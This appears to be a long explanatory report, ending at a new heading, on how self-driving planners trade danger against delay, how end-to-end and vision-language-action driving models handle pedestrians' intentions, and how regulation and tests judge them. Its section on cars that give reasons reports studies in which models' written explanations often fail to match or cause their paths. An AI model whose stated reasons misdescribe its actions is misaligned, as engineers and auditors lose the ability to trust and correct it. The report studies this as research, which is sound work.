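A car that assumes pedestrians might run at 4 metres per second instead of 2 is safer, but also slower. Most planners have a setting for this trade-off, such as a penalty for collisions, a limit on risk or an assumed top speed, and engineers must choose its value. Plotting danger against delay for each value gives a trade-off curve. Sunberg and Kochenderfer drew these curves for their freeway planners by running each planner with five different weights on safety.

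### Why one number misleads

Suppose a car passes 10,000 pedestrians near the kerb, 100 of whom will cross. Two hypothetical planners each sort the pedestrians into high, medium and low risk. The car has a close call whenever someone crosses and it hasn't stopped for that person's risk group.

| Car stops for | Planner A: stops | Planner A: close calls | Planner B: stops | Planner B: close calls |
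|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk only | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | 15 |
| High and medium risk | 4,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

Planner B has better forecasts, so its whole curve is better. But if one company tests A on its second setting and another tests B on its first, A has 5 close calls and B has 15.

Giving both planners the same weight on safety doesn't fix this. If one close call counts as much as 2,000 stops, A does best by stopping for everyone, which takes 10,000 stops. B does best by stopping only for the high and medium groups. That takes 2,000 stops and leads to two close calls, equivalent to 2,000 + 2 × 2,000 = 6,000 stops. B is the better planner but has two close calls to A's none, because it used its better forecasts to avoid 8,000 stops. A fair test holds either danger or delay equal and compares the planners on the other.

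Avoiding a close call also takes more extra stops further along the curve. Moving planner A from the first setting to the second adds 120 stops for each close call avoided, while moving it from the second to the third adds 1,200.

### When caution adds danger

The table leaves out the traffic behind the car. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph brakes at 6 metres per second squared for a pedestrian who was never going to cross. A driver following 15 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. The cars collide, because the driver needed a gap of 20 metres to stop in time. If the first car had braked at 3 metres per second squared and the driver behind had still braked at 6, the gap would have shrunk by less than 7 metres.

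Past some point, more caution can increase both delay and danger. Human drivers may also become more aggressive around cars that seem too cautious, according to one respondent quoted in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but it is plausible, since some drivers already take risks to overtake slow vehicles such as tractors.

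### A margin that shrinks as the belief sharpens

A planner might improve its curve by being cautious only while it is unsure. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, built a planner that does this. It represents another driver's hidden trait, from cooperative to aggressive, as a single number with a bell-curve belief. If $P$ is the variance of that belief, the planner tries to satisfy

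$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05}(Z) \ge h_{\text{safe}} + \kappa P$$

Here $Z$ is the safety margin, such as the distance to a collision, and CVaR is its average over the worst 5% of cases. The car always needs a margin of at least $h_{\text{safe}}$, and $\kappa$ sets how much more it needs when it is unsure about the driver.

Suppose $h_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 metre and $\kappa$ is 0.5 metres. At first the variance is 4, so the car needs a gap of 3 metres. The expected gap is 6 metres with a standard deviation of 2. For a bell curve, the average of the worst 5% lies 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, which gives 1.9 metres, so the plan doesn't meet the requirement. After the car has watched the driver, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation of the gap is 1 metre. The expected gap hasn't changed, but the car now needs only 1.1 metres and the average of the worst 5% is 3.9 metres, so the plan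 meets the requirement. Uncertainty about the driver can make the requirement harder to meet in two ways, by raising the gap the car needs and by widening the range of possible gaps.

The planner also limits how quickly the car can use up spare margin, and the limit is stricter when the belief is vague. These limits don't guarantee safety, because the planner can break them for a penalty.

A second term rewards probing. The planner converts the variance $P$ into a "clarity" score, $1/(1+P)$, and penalizes low clarity over the next few seconds. Starting from a clarity of 0.5, three equally informative observations might raise it to 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. Each one adds less than the last, so the incentive to probe fades without a separate stopping rule.

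To see which parts mattered, Wang and colleagues ran 2,880 simulations of merges and junctions without signals. They varied the initial uncertainty, the sensing quality, the size of the CVaR tail and the other driver's aggressiveness.

| Version | Succeeded | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probes, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
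| Probes, with the adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

The full planner was both faster and safer than the version that probed without the adaptive margin. Whether it is better than the other two planners depends on how much delay is acceptable to avoid a collision. It took 0.62 seconds longer per run than the planner that ignored uncertainty, but had 47 fewer collisions per 1,000 runs. That is about 13 seconds of delay for each collision avoided, which is a very worthwhile trade.

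The fixed margin added another 2.29 seconds per run and avoided four more collisions per 1,000 runs, which is about nine and a half minutes of delay for each collision avoided. On a real street, most people would accept that delay to avoid a crash. However, the version with the fixed margin also failed without colliding in 12.8% of runs, compared with 6.2% for the full planner, and a car stuck at a junction causes problems that the average time may not reflect. The evidence for a real difference in collisions is also borderline at best, because even if each version had 2,880 runs of its own, the rates would amount to about 14 collisions with the fixed margin and 26 with the full planner.

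Each version was also tested at only one margin setting, so the results don't show how it trades speed against collisions. A slightly looser fixed margin might have made the car much faster with few extra collisions. Running each version with several margins would have tested this.

A separate comparison tested each of five planners in 500 simulated merges and 500 simulated junction crossings. The new planner collided in 1.2% of merges and 1.4% of crossings. Its closest rival, D-MPPI, which also learns about the other driver as it goes, collided in 1.4% and 1.6%, which is one more collision in each setting. D-MPPI was faster, taking 5.5 seconds to merge and 6.5 to cross, compared with 6.0 and 7.5 for the new planner. These results don't show that the new planner has a better curve than D-MPPI, although it clearly beat two of the others on collisions and success. One of those two kept the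 largest worst-case margin in merges, 2.1 metres, but still collided in 3.2% of them, so a large average margin is also poor evidence of safety.

The simulations had only two vehicles, so nothing could hit the car from behind when it braked. The driver's trait also stayed fixed throughout each encounter. Wang and colleagues prove that remaining uncertainty limits how much worse the planner can do than one that knows the trait, but the proof assumes that the belief's variance is accurate, which is the method's weak point. The variance comes from a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that represents beliefs as bell curves. In this filter, the variance depends on how noisy the measurements are and hardly at all on what they show. If a driver does something that no value of the trait explains, the estimate changes but the variance still shrinks, so the car reduces its margin.

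The planner also needed 0.32 seconds per plan in merges and 0.65 at junctions, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds.

### What one in a thousand permits

A limit of one violation per 1,000 encounters can still allow frequent violations. A car that has 100 encounters a day at that limit will average one violation every ten days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars will average 100 violations a day.

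Human drivers do far better than that. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, and police record around 6 million crashes, or roughly one per 500,000 miles. If the car covers 100 miles a day, it has a violation every 1,000 miles, about 500 times the rate of police-recorded crashes among human drivers.

That comparison is too harsh for three reasons. Many minor crashes never reach the police, and city streets have more crashes per mile than the national average suggests. Most importantly, a violation may be only a near miss. If one violation in 100 ends in a crash, the car crashes every 100,000 miles, which is still five times the human rate. To match the human rate, the limit would have to be one in 5,000, or one in 500,000 if every violation were a crash.

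Most encounters carry much less risk than the limit allows. But a planner designed to save time will take risks up to the limit whenever that lets the car go sooner.

By the same arithmetic, the 0.9% collision rate in the simulations would mean nearly one crash a day. The figure is not a forecast for real traffic, because the simulations consisted entirely of conflicts, many with poor sensing. But it does show that a planner can far outperform its rivals in a paper and still be nowhere near ready for real streets.

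### Waymo's move along the curve

By mid-2025, people in San Francisco had noticed Waymo's cars driving less timidly. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), drawing on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that the cars had begun rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Most human drivers do this, though it may technically break the rules. Waymo later confirmed that it had made its cars more assertive on purpose.

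Katherine Bindley, who covered the change for The Wall Street Journal, told NPR that Waymo's older cars always let someone else go first when two cars reached a four-way stop together. The newer ones were more likely to go if they arrived first. People had also seen them change lanes without signalling. Bindley said Waymo was clear that it had not set out to make its cars bend the rules.

Residents saw drawbacks to both cautious and assertive driving. Jennifer Jeffries told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo once left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She had avoided taking Waymos downtown, but now thought they manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver. Cossette Drossler had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at a junction without stopping, and felt conflicted. She didn't want to sit behind one that stopped completely on an empty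 street.

The cars may have started moving sooner because better software let them do so at the same level of risk, which would be a better curve, or because Waymo accepted more risk with the same forecasts, which would be a different point on the old curve. Someone waiting at a four-way stop could not tell which had happened. Outsiders would need Waymo to publish delays and close calls for the same streets before and after the change.

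### Whose risk counts

A trade-off curve with one axis for danger treats everyone's danger as the same. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist. If it stays in its lane, the expected harm is 1 to its passengers and 20 to the cyclist. If it moves half a metre away from the cyclist, these become 2 and 12. If it moves much further, into the path of oncoming traffic, they become 12 and 11. The car would stay in its lane to minimize harm to its passengers. It would move furthest to minimize harm to the cyclist, but this gives the highest total harm, 23. It would move half a metre to minimize the total, which is then 14.

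In February 2026, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues tested these three approaches in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, calling them egoistic, altruistic and collective. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision, and let it differ between the two sides for two reasons. A crash may hurt one side more, as with the cyclist. One side may also know less about the other, as when a car overtakes through a driver's blind spot and cuts in. Even if the car estimates that the gap is safe, cutting in may alarm the other driver.

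Their planner balanced risk against keeping to a desired path and speed. They ran it on 683 scenarios of T-junctions, merges and highway driving, with three levels of uncertainty about what the car would do next. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk, because it exposed the car to much more danger without consistently making other people much safer.

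Considering others reduced progress very little. At the T-junctions, the collective planner travelled about 1% less far on average than the egoistic one, although it sometimes let a car pass where the egoistic planner would have turned first. In a merge, it sped up into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they were less sure. Being assertive only when others can predict the car seems easier to defend than a setting that makes it bolder with everyone.

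However, the simulated road users didn't react, so a driver surprised by the car never braked or swerved. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set other people's uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict a self-driving car are still at an early stage. A real car would have to estimate whether a driver had seen it, and would sometimes be wrong.

Minimising total risk can also be unfair. If a manoeuvre reduces the risk to each of ten drivers by 1 and raises a cyclist's by 8, the total falls by 2, but the drivers are safer only because the cyclist is in more danger. Passengers chose to get into the car, which is a reason to give more weight to people outside it, though a company has a commercial reason to favour its passengers.

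### What the law requires

British law addresses both the level of risk and its distribution. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is also the legal benchmark for human drivers. That standard is higher than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

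The UK government's draft safety principles, published in June 2026, say that cars should anticipate hazards, behave predictably and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A manoeuvre that makes ten drivers safer but puts a cyclist at greater risk might therefore fail, even if it lowers the total risk. The principles also say that comparisons with human drivers should use drivers who are unimpaired and attentive and who follow traffic rules. That matters for a car that learned from recorded traffic, where many drivers roll through stop signs. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, an article by the law firm CMS.

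The draft sets no numerical target. The government argues that early fleets will be too small to give statistically meaningful results, that safety varies by type of road, and that crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorize a car. It plans to instead assess how a car drives, much as a driving examiner does.

The argument about data is sound. Even a fleet that never crashed would have to drive about 1.5 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it crashed less than once per 500,000 miles, and far more to support any conclusion about its death rate. But behaviour tests can also miss rare failures. A car that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of completing a test of 100 encounters without failing.

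International rules set nearly the same standard. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, record safety data and monitor performance after launch.

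The rules are not yet in force. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives countries in a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The United States belongs to a separate 1998 agreement. Countries in that agreement decide through their own procedures whether to adopt a global rule, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

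The UN rules also deal with too much caution. The draft required cars to prevent collisions and also to avoid "unreasonable disruption to traffic flow", according to comments on it by Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization. A car that froze at every junction could therefore break the rules even if it never hit anything. In April, Britain proposed guidance on what counts as unreasonable disruption, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes. Joining from a ramp or waiting at a turn would count as normal interaction, even if other drivers had to adjust their speed.

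Neither "competent and careful" nor "unreasonable" is defined numerically. Further proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would treat the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they applied it, for example by comparing the car with a model driver or by assessing its behaviour, and the guidance would not favour any one method.

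That leaves each manufacturer a good deal of freedom to choose its own balance between progress and safety, then argue that a careful driver would have chosen the same one. Consumer Reports objected to this in February. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in once they are on the road, so Consumer Reports asked for objective criteria, independent assessment of each company's safety case, and reports that include miles driven as well as crashes.

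## Do cars trained end to end still reason about intentions?

Engineers who build an explicit planner can look up its risk limit and check what probability it gave to a pedestrian crossing. This is much harder in a car trained end to end, where neural networks turn camera images and other sensor data into a path, and training adjusts the whole system together to improve the driving. Engineers don't have to list the possible intentions for such a system, and it may contain no number that represents the probability of a pedestrian crossing.

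The car may still respond to intentions. A planner with an explicit belief $b_t$ works in two steps, while an end-to-end network goes straight from observations to an action:

$$b_t = \text{update}(b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \quad a_t = \pi(b_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_t = f_\theta(o_{t-k}, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the latest observation, $a_t$ is the action and $\theta$ stands for the network's learned weights. A belief only summarizes what the car has observed and done, so a network given a long enough history has the same evidence and could learn something equivalent. But training evaluates only the driving, so the network learns whatever improves its actions on the training data, and nobody specifies how it represents that information.

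### Four places to look for a belief

In cars trained end to end, the closest equivalent to reasoning about intentions is memory. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, unofficial notes on a 2025 talk by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes a network that takes in 30 seconds of history from seven cameras, about 2 billion pieces of data, and produces the next steering and acceleration. A pedestrian's hesitation ten seconds ago could still affect the car's speed if the network learned during training to use that evidence.

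A network can also propose several paths, but uncertainty about the car's own path is a poor guide to uncertainty about other people. If the network proposes both braking and driving on, the reason may be that the pedestrian's intention is unclear, but two paths may also differ only because the car can pass a parked van at two different distances. And even when the pedestrian's intention is unclear, the network may propose only a gentle slowdown, because that works whether or not she crosses.

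Some systems include a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how the scene will change if the car takes a given action. *V2X-WAM* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Drive-WM generates images of the future for different manoeuvres and uses them to compare plans, while LAW predicts a compressed description of the scene. The paper's own system proposes a path, forecasts where traffic will go if the car follows it, then adjusts the path. This avoids the fixed forecast that caused trouble in Alice's merge, though a world model trained on recordings can still learn that merging makes people yield. Other world models are used mainly for training and testing, such as the one Waymo (2026) announced in February, which generates simulated camera and lidar data.

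Reasoning about intentions has most recently appeared in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and words as input and produces a path, often after writing a reason for it.

### What imitation gets wrong

Many end-to-end networks learn by imitating recorded human drivers. If training penalizes the squared distance from what the driver did, the single output that minimizes the penalty is the average of what drivers did in similar scenes, which can be worse than anything they did.

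Suppose a 5-metre car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from a crosswalk, and a pedestrian will reach its path in 2.5 seconds. Half of human drivers brake at 3 metres per second squared and stop 3.3 metres short of the crosswalk. The other half accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and clear it after 2.1 seconds. The average of these two responses is to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. A car that does this reaches the crosswalk after 2.1 seconds and does not clear it until 2.7, so it hits the pedestrian.

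A network that outputs several paths can keep braking and accelerating apart. Flow matching, which Nvidia's Alpamayo models use, does this by starting from random noise. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the training rule, which mixes a recorded action $a$ with noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a, \qquad v_t^* = a - \epsilon$$

The network learns the velocity $v_t^*$ that leads from the noise to the action. When driving, it starts from fresh noise and follows its learned velocities in small steps. The first steps move towards an average of braking and accelerating. Once the partly formed action is closer to one of the two, the velocities lead to that one, so different noise can produce different manoeuvres.

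Several outputs don't help when the network has learned a false cause. A car that waits five seconds at a red light is stationary for about 50 consecutive recordings and starts moving in one. A network that learns "if stopped, stay stopped" will be right 98% of the time and never pull away. The pedestrian model that relied on the recording car's speed had a similar problem. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Song and colleagues in which driving models still planned well without camera images, but planned worse without the background information supplied with them as text. A model like that could score well on recordings without using the pedestrian's movements.

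Errors also accumulate, because a car that drifts slightly reaches positions that careful drivers rarely enter, and the training data has few examples of how to recover from them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes human demonstrations as a fixed and narrow source of experience. It instead trains a planner in simulation, where the car's own actions affect what it encounters next.

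### Ranking proposals by their worst futures

Once a network proposes several paths, something has to choose between them. DrivoR, a camera-only system, proposes 64 and gives each a single score. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, kept its cameras and proposals and replaced the scoring. Their system generates four possible futures for each scene, estimates how every proposal would turn out in each one, and ranks the proposals by

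$$J = \mu - 0.5\,(\mu - \text{CVaR}_{0.2}) - 0.1\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average outcome (higher is better), CVaR covers the worst 20%, and $\sigma$ measures how much the outcome varies between futures. Suppose one path averages 80 but only 20 in its worst fifth, while another always scores 78. The first gets at most 50 and the second gets 78, so the car takes the second. DrivoR might well have picked the first.

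| Test | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM-v1, overall score | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| NAVSIM-v1, progress | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| NAVSIM-v2, hard scenes | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| HUGSIM, closed-loop | 35.7 | 39.5 |

The human driver scored 94.8 on NAVSIM-v1, where traffic doesn't react to the car. Safety improved on that benchmark but progress fell slightly, as would be expected from a more cautious ranking.

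Considering tail risk accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues added their components one at a time, the risk-sensitive ranking raised the NAVSIM-v1 score by 0.3 and the NAVSIM-v2 score by 0.7. An earlier addition, working out each path's consequences step by step, had raised those scores by 0.6 and 1.7.

The four futures are also unnamed and have no probabilities. Training weights them equally, so the worst 20% of the target outcomes is always the worst future. Training therefore treats a danger with a real probability of 1% as 25% likely if one of the futures contains it, and ignores it if none does. That may be good enough for ranking paths, but engineers cannot use it to state a risk limit.

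### Learning to discount a forecast

Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded driver with a reward and lets the network learn by trial and error. Its simplest use here keeps the intention forecast. UAMP, the robust planner by Cheng and colleagues, works from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so it isn't end to end, but it shows how a learned policy can absorb uncertainty. During training, it estimates the value of a situation as

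$$y = r + \gamma \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[V(o')\big]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(o')$ is the value of what comes next, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set around the network's forecast. An ordinary method would use the network's forecast alone.

Suppose a driver has a 0.8 probability of staying in lane and a 0.2 probability of cutting in, and these outcomes are worth 10 and −50. The expected value is −2. The entropy of this forecast is 0.5, so UAMP's worst case raises the probability of a cut-in by 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.7, and the value falls to −32. If the forecast were 98% to 2%, the value would fall only from 8.8 to 2.9.

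On a two-lane road, UAMP completed every trip without a collision, while two learning planners that treated their forecasts as certain did so on 94% and 91% of trips. A rule-based planner matched UAMP's safety and travel time but gave a much rougher ride. UAMP's caution is built into its network's weights, so engineers can make it more cautious by retraining it, but they can't lower a risk limit from 1% to 0.1% and know how the car will behave.

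### Practising against copies

Self-play uses neither recorded drivers nor a forecast. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Up to 150 road users share each map, and one network controls all of them. Each has its own destination, size and reward weights, so some drive cautiously, some tend to run red lights and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. None can observe another's destination or reward. The network therefore had to learn to drive among road users with hidden intentions and traits, without being given a list of either.

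The training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine and cost less than $8,000. The policy beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks, including nuPlan, without training on any of them. It collided in 15 of nuPlan's 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed nine of these collisions to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action, and two to other road users who broke traffic-light rules.

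This network has no memory and doesn't receive other vehicles' acceleration, so it can't distinguish a driver who has begun to yield, slowing from 15 to 14.5 metres per second, from one cruising at 14.5. It still turned left when an oncoming driver yielded, waited when the driver didn't, and changed lanes to avoid an aggressive cut-in. In these tests, quick reactions seem to have removed much of the need to maintain a belief about other drivers' intentions. They can't remove all of it, because a car that reacts only to the present retains nothing about a driver who has just refused to let someone else in.

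In a separate simulation, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 per police-reported crash for American drivers. But every other road user was a copy of the same network, with its settings changed to favour safety, so the simulation did not test the policy against drivers who follow different conventions.

Real traffic is less uniform, and policies trained with copies of themselves may not learn to drive as people do. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with other software, with the aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's and sometimes drove differently from people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained through self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, and uses a model of human driving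 to keep them closer to what people do. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small amount of human driving data.

A policy may not need to train alongside copies of itself. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained with up to ten copies and twice as many training updates did about as well as one trained without copies.

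### Cars that give reasons

Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a one-sentence "chain of causation" before they produce a path of 64 points covering 6.4 seconds. Nvidia's example of such a sentence is "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones". Partly because the models are large, Nvidia presents them as teachers from which developers can build their own systems. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) found that writing the reasoning was the main cause of delay.

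Even when a sentence of this kind accurately describes why the car acted, it gives much less information than a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible intention. The car could produce "Slow down for the pedestrian" whether the chance that she will cross is 5% or 95%, and the sentence usually leaves out the intentions that the car considered and rejected.

The written reason may also have little influence on the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* explains that the part of Alpamayo that produces the path draws on the model's internal record of everything it has processed, including the images, the car's recent motion, the prompt and the written reason. Nothing in this design forces it to use the reason. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning,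 which reflects how the model reached its decision. Writing reasons during training could therefore improve a model's driving even if those reasons didn't explain its decisions.

### Do the reasons match the driving?

Manalu and colleagues tested this on four models. They let each model write its reason, changed the text (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), and had the model produce a path from the edited reason and the same images. To separate meaning from wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

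Changing the meaning of the text had a small effect on the path in every model. The effect was largest in Alpamayo 1.5, at 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. In AutoVLA and ORION, it was only about 3% of the camera effect, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless characters had about 16% of the camera effect. Those two models seem to depend on having some text there, but hardly on its meaning.

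A second test compared each model's original reason with its own path:

| Model | Scenes with a stated left or right | Path ended on that side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss. Their scores may be too low, because the test uses only where the path ends. A car that nudges left around cones on a road that bends right would count as a mismatch.

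The reasons AutoVLA gave matched its paths 93% of the time, yet changing the meaning of those reasons barely changed the paths. The two probably match because both come from the same inputs, such as the driving instruction. An auditor who checked only whether they match would wrongly conclude that the reasons explain the paths.

Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the images. When they removed an object cited in a model's reason, such as a stopped truck, the new reason no longer included it, which is encouraging. But the new path didn't always match the new reason.

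*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a more favourable result from another study, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning causally affects its actions, while ORION's doesn't. The two studies agree about ORION, and both find that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the content of its reasons. But they measured different things. VLADriveBench compared reasons with whether the car sped up, held its speed or slowed down. Speed matters more than direction for a pedestrian at the kerb, so Alpamayo's reasons may be more informative about yielding than the coin-toss result suggests.

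Training can make a car's reasons match its actions more closely. Gammelli and Pavone raised this faithfulness by 4% over the best existing alignment method and by 18% over training that only reduced path errors, with similar driving performance.

### What the companies have disclosed

Waymo gave the fullest account in December 2025. One part of its model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a second, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a decoder that produces the forecasts and the car's path. Training can pass corrections through the whole system, but Waymo also keeps an explicit list of objects and their properties to check the result. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so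 they give the driving system hints.

Tesla describes its driving system as a single network. Teslarati, a Tesla news site, reported Elluswamy saying that training signals flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs" and that the network can pick up whether an animal means to cross or stay put. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), the page for his June keynote, says the system uses cameras without radar, lidar or detailed maps. The system can also produce predictions and answer questions about its decisions, but according to a summary by Merritt, who follows the company on social media, these outputs help engineers debug the system and don't drive the car. So, like a VLA's written reasons, they could be wrong about why the system acted.

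Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the contrast between Waymo's supposedly handwritten rules and Tesla's use of machine learning. Waymo had already built EMMA, a research model that turns camera images into a planned path, but found that it reasoned poorly about space and needed a lot of computing power.

These accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge how the cars handle intentions. Waymo doesn't say in its two posts whether the car weighs several possible futures when it picks a path, how well calibrated its probabilities are or how much risk it accepts. Tesla gives no measurement to support its claim about animals. Someone who sees a car slow near a hesitant pedestrian can't tell whether it is using a probability, a learned habit or a fixed rule.

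### Inspection against coverage

Supporters of explicit beliefs value being able to trace a mistake to its source. If a car with explicit beliefs hits a pedestrian, engineers can check whether it estimated a 0.1% or a 30% chance that she would cross, and therefore whether to fix the forecast or the risk limit. Waymo makes a version of this argument against pure end-to-end systems, which it calls black boxes, though it also has an interest in promoting its own competing design.

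Supporters of learned systems reply that an explicit belief covers only the intentions somebody listed. The pedestrian who stepped into the road to open a car door was doing something the list left out. A network that has trained on many people getting into parked cars may give her room. Learned systems also improve with more data and computing power, as Waymo's research forecasters did, while someone has to extend a list by hand.

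Both advantages are smaller than they sound. A limit of 0.1% is of little use if the forecast it relies on is wrong. A network copes with unlisted behaviour only if its training data contained something similar, and nobody can confirm that by reading the weights. Researchers are trying to make such models easier to check. Motional, a self-driving company, has worked with MIT on a network that makes a driving model's decisions easier to interpret.

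### A checker behind the network

Several companies combine learned planning with separate safety checks. PlusAI, which makes self-driving trucks, trains its planner partly through self-play. The planner proposes several paths, and according to PlusAI (2026), a separate layer called Guardrails checks them against collision and other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. Waymo's validation layer, which the company calls a "hard backstop", checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes a different kind of check for VLAs, a monitor that tests whether the path matches the written reason while the car is driving. The monitor could catch a car that writes "yield" and accelerates, but not one that yields to the wrong person.

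A checker still has to make assumptions about where people will go. If it assumes the worst, the car becomes overly cautious again, as with reachable sets. If it uses forecasts from the network it is checking, it can repeat that network's mistakes. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but its December post says that the decoder that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating that path. It is unclear how much the layer and the decoder share.

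The checker also needs at least one safe proposal to choose from. If each of 64 proposals had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, the car would practically always have a safe one left. But proposals from one network tend to share assumptions. If all 64 depend on the bus driver yielding, a good checker will reject them all, and the car will have to fall back on an emergency manoeuvre.

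## What do simulations and road records show?

Developers test a planner on recordings, in simulators and on closed tracks before it is used on public roads. These tests differ mainly in whether other road users can react to the car.

| Test | Do other people react to the car? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with recorded driving | No, and the planner's choices have no consequences | Rewards copying the human driver |
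| Replay | No, they repeat their recorded movements | A recorded driver may run into a car that slows where the original didn't |
| Simulation with reactive traffic | Yes, as the simulator's model of people dictates | The model may be wrong |
| Track | Yes, if real people take part | Few encounters, and nobody is in real danger |
| Public roads | Yes | Serious crashes are rare, and no encounter can be repeated exactly |

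Engineers call the first kind of test open-loop and the others closed-loop. Replay counts as closed-loop even though the car's actions change only its own position. The 46 crosswalk trials with a manikin on a remote-controlled cart show how limited a track test can be.

### Copying a driver is not the same as driving

An open-loop test measures how far the planned path is from the one the human driver took, so it can give a planner that hits something a better score than one that doesn't. Suppose the human passed a parked van with 0.8 metres to spare. A planner that leaves 1.8 metres is off by 1 metre, while one that steers 0.9 metres closer than the human did scrapes the van but is off by only 0.9 metres.

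nuPlan combined 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator, which let researchers in 2023 compare how closely planners matched the recordings with how well they drove in closed loop, where a planner's decisions affect what happens next. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that planners that matched the recordings more closely did not necessarily drive better. A rule-based planner from over twenty years earlier beat all the leading learned planners in closed loop, and a hybrid of rules and learning won that year's nuPlan competition. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's own paper, reported the same pattern and attributed it to the accumulation of learned planners' errors.

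Learned planners have since improved a great deal. *MDG* (2025) lists these closed-loop scores on nuPlan's regular scenes:

| Planner | Replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (the old rule-based planner) | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed (a newer rule-based planner) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.9 | 82.8 |

The learned planner now easily outperforms the old rules. But its score drops seven points when the traffic can react, while PDM-Closed's drops less than one. The simulated drivers may explain this more than either planner does.

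### Simulated drivers who always brake

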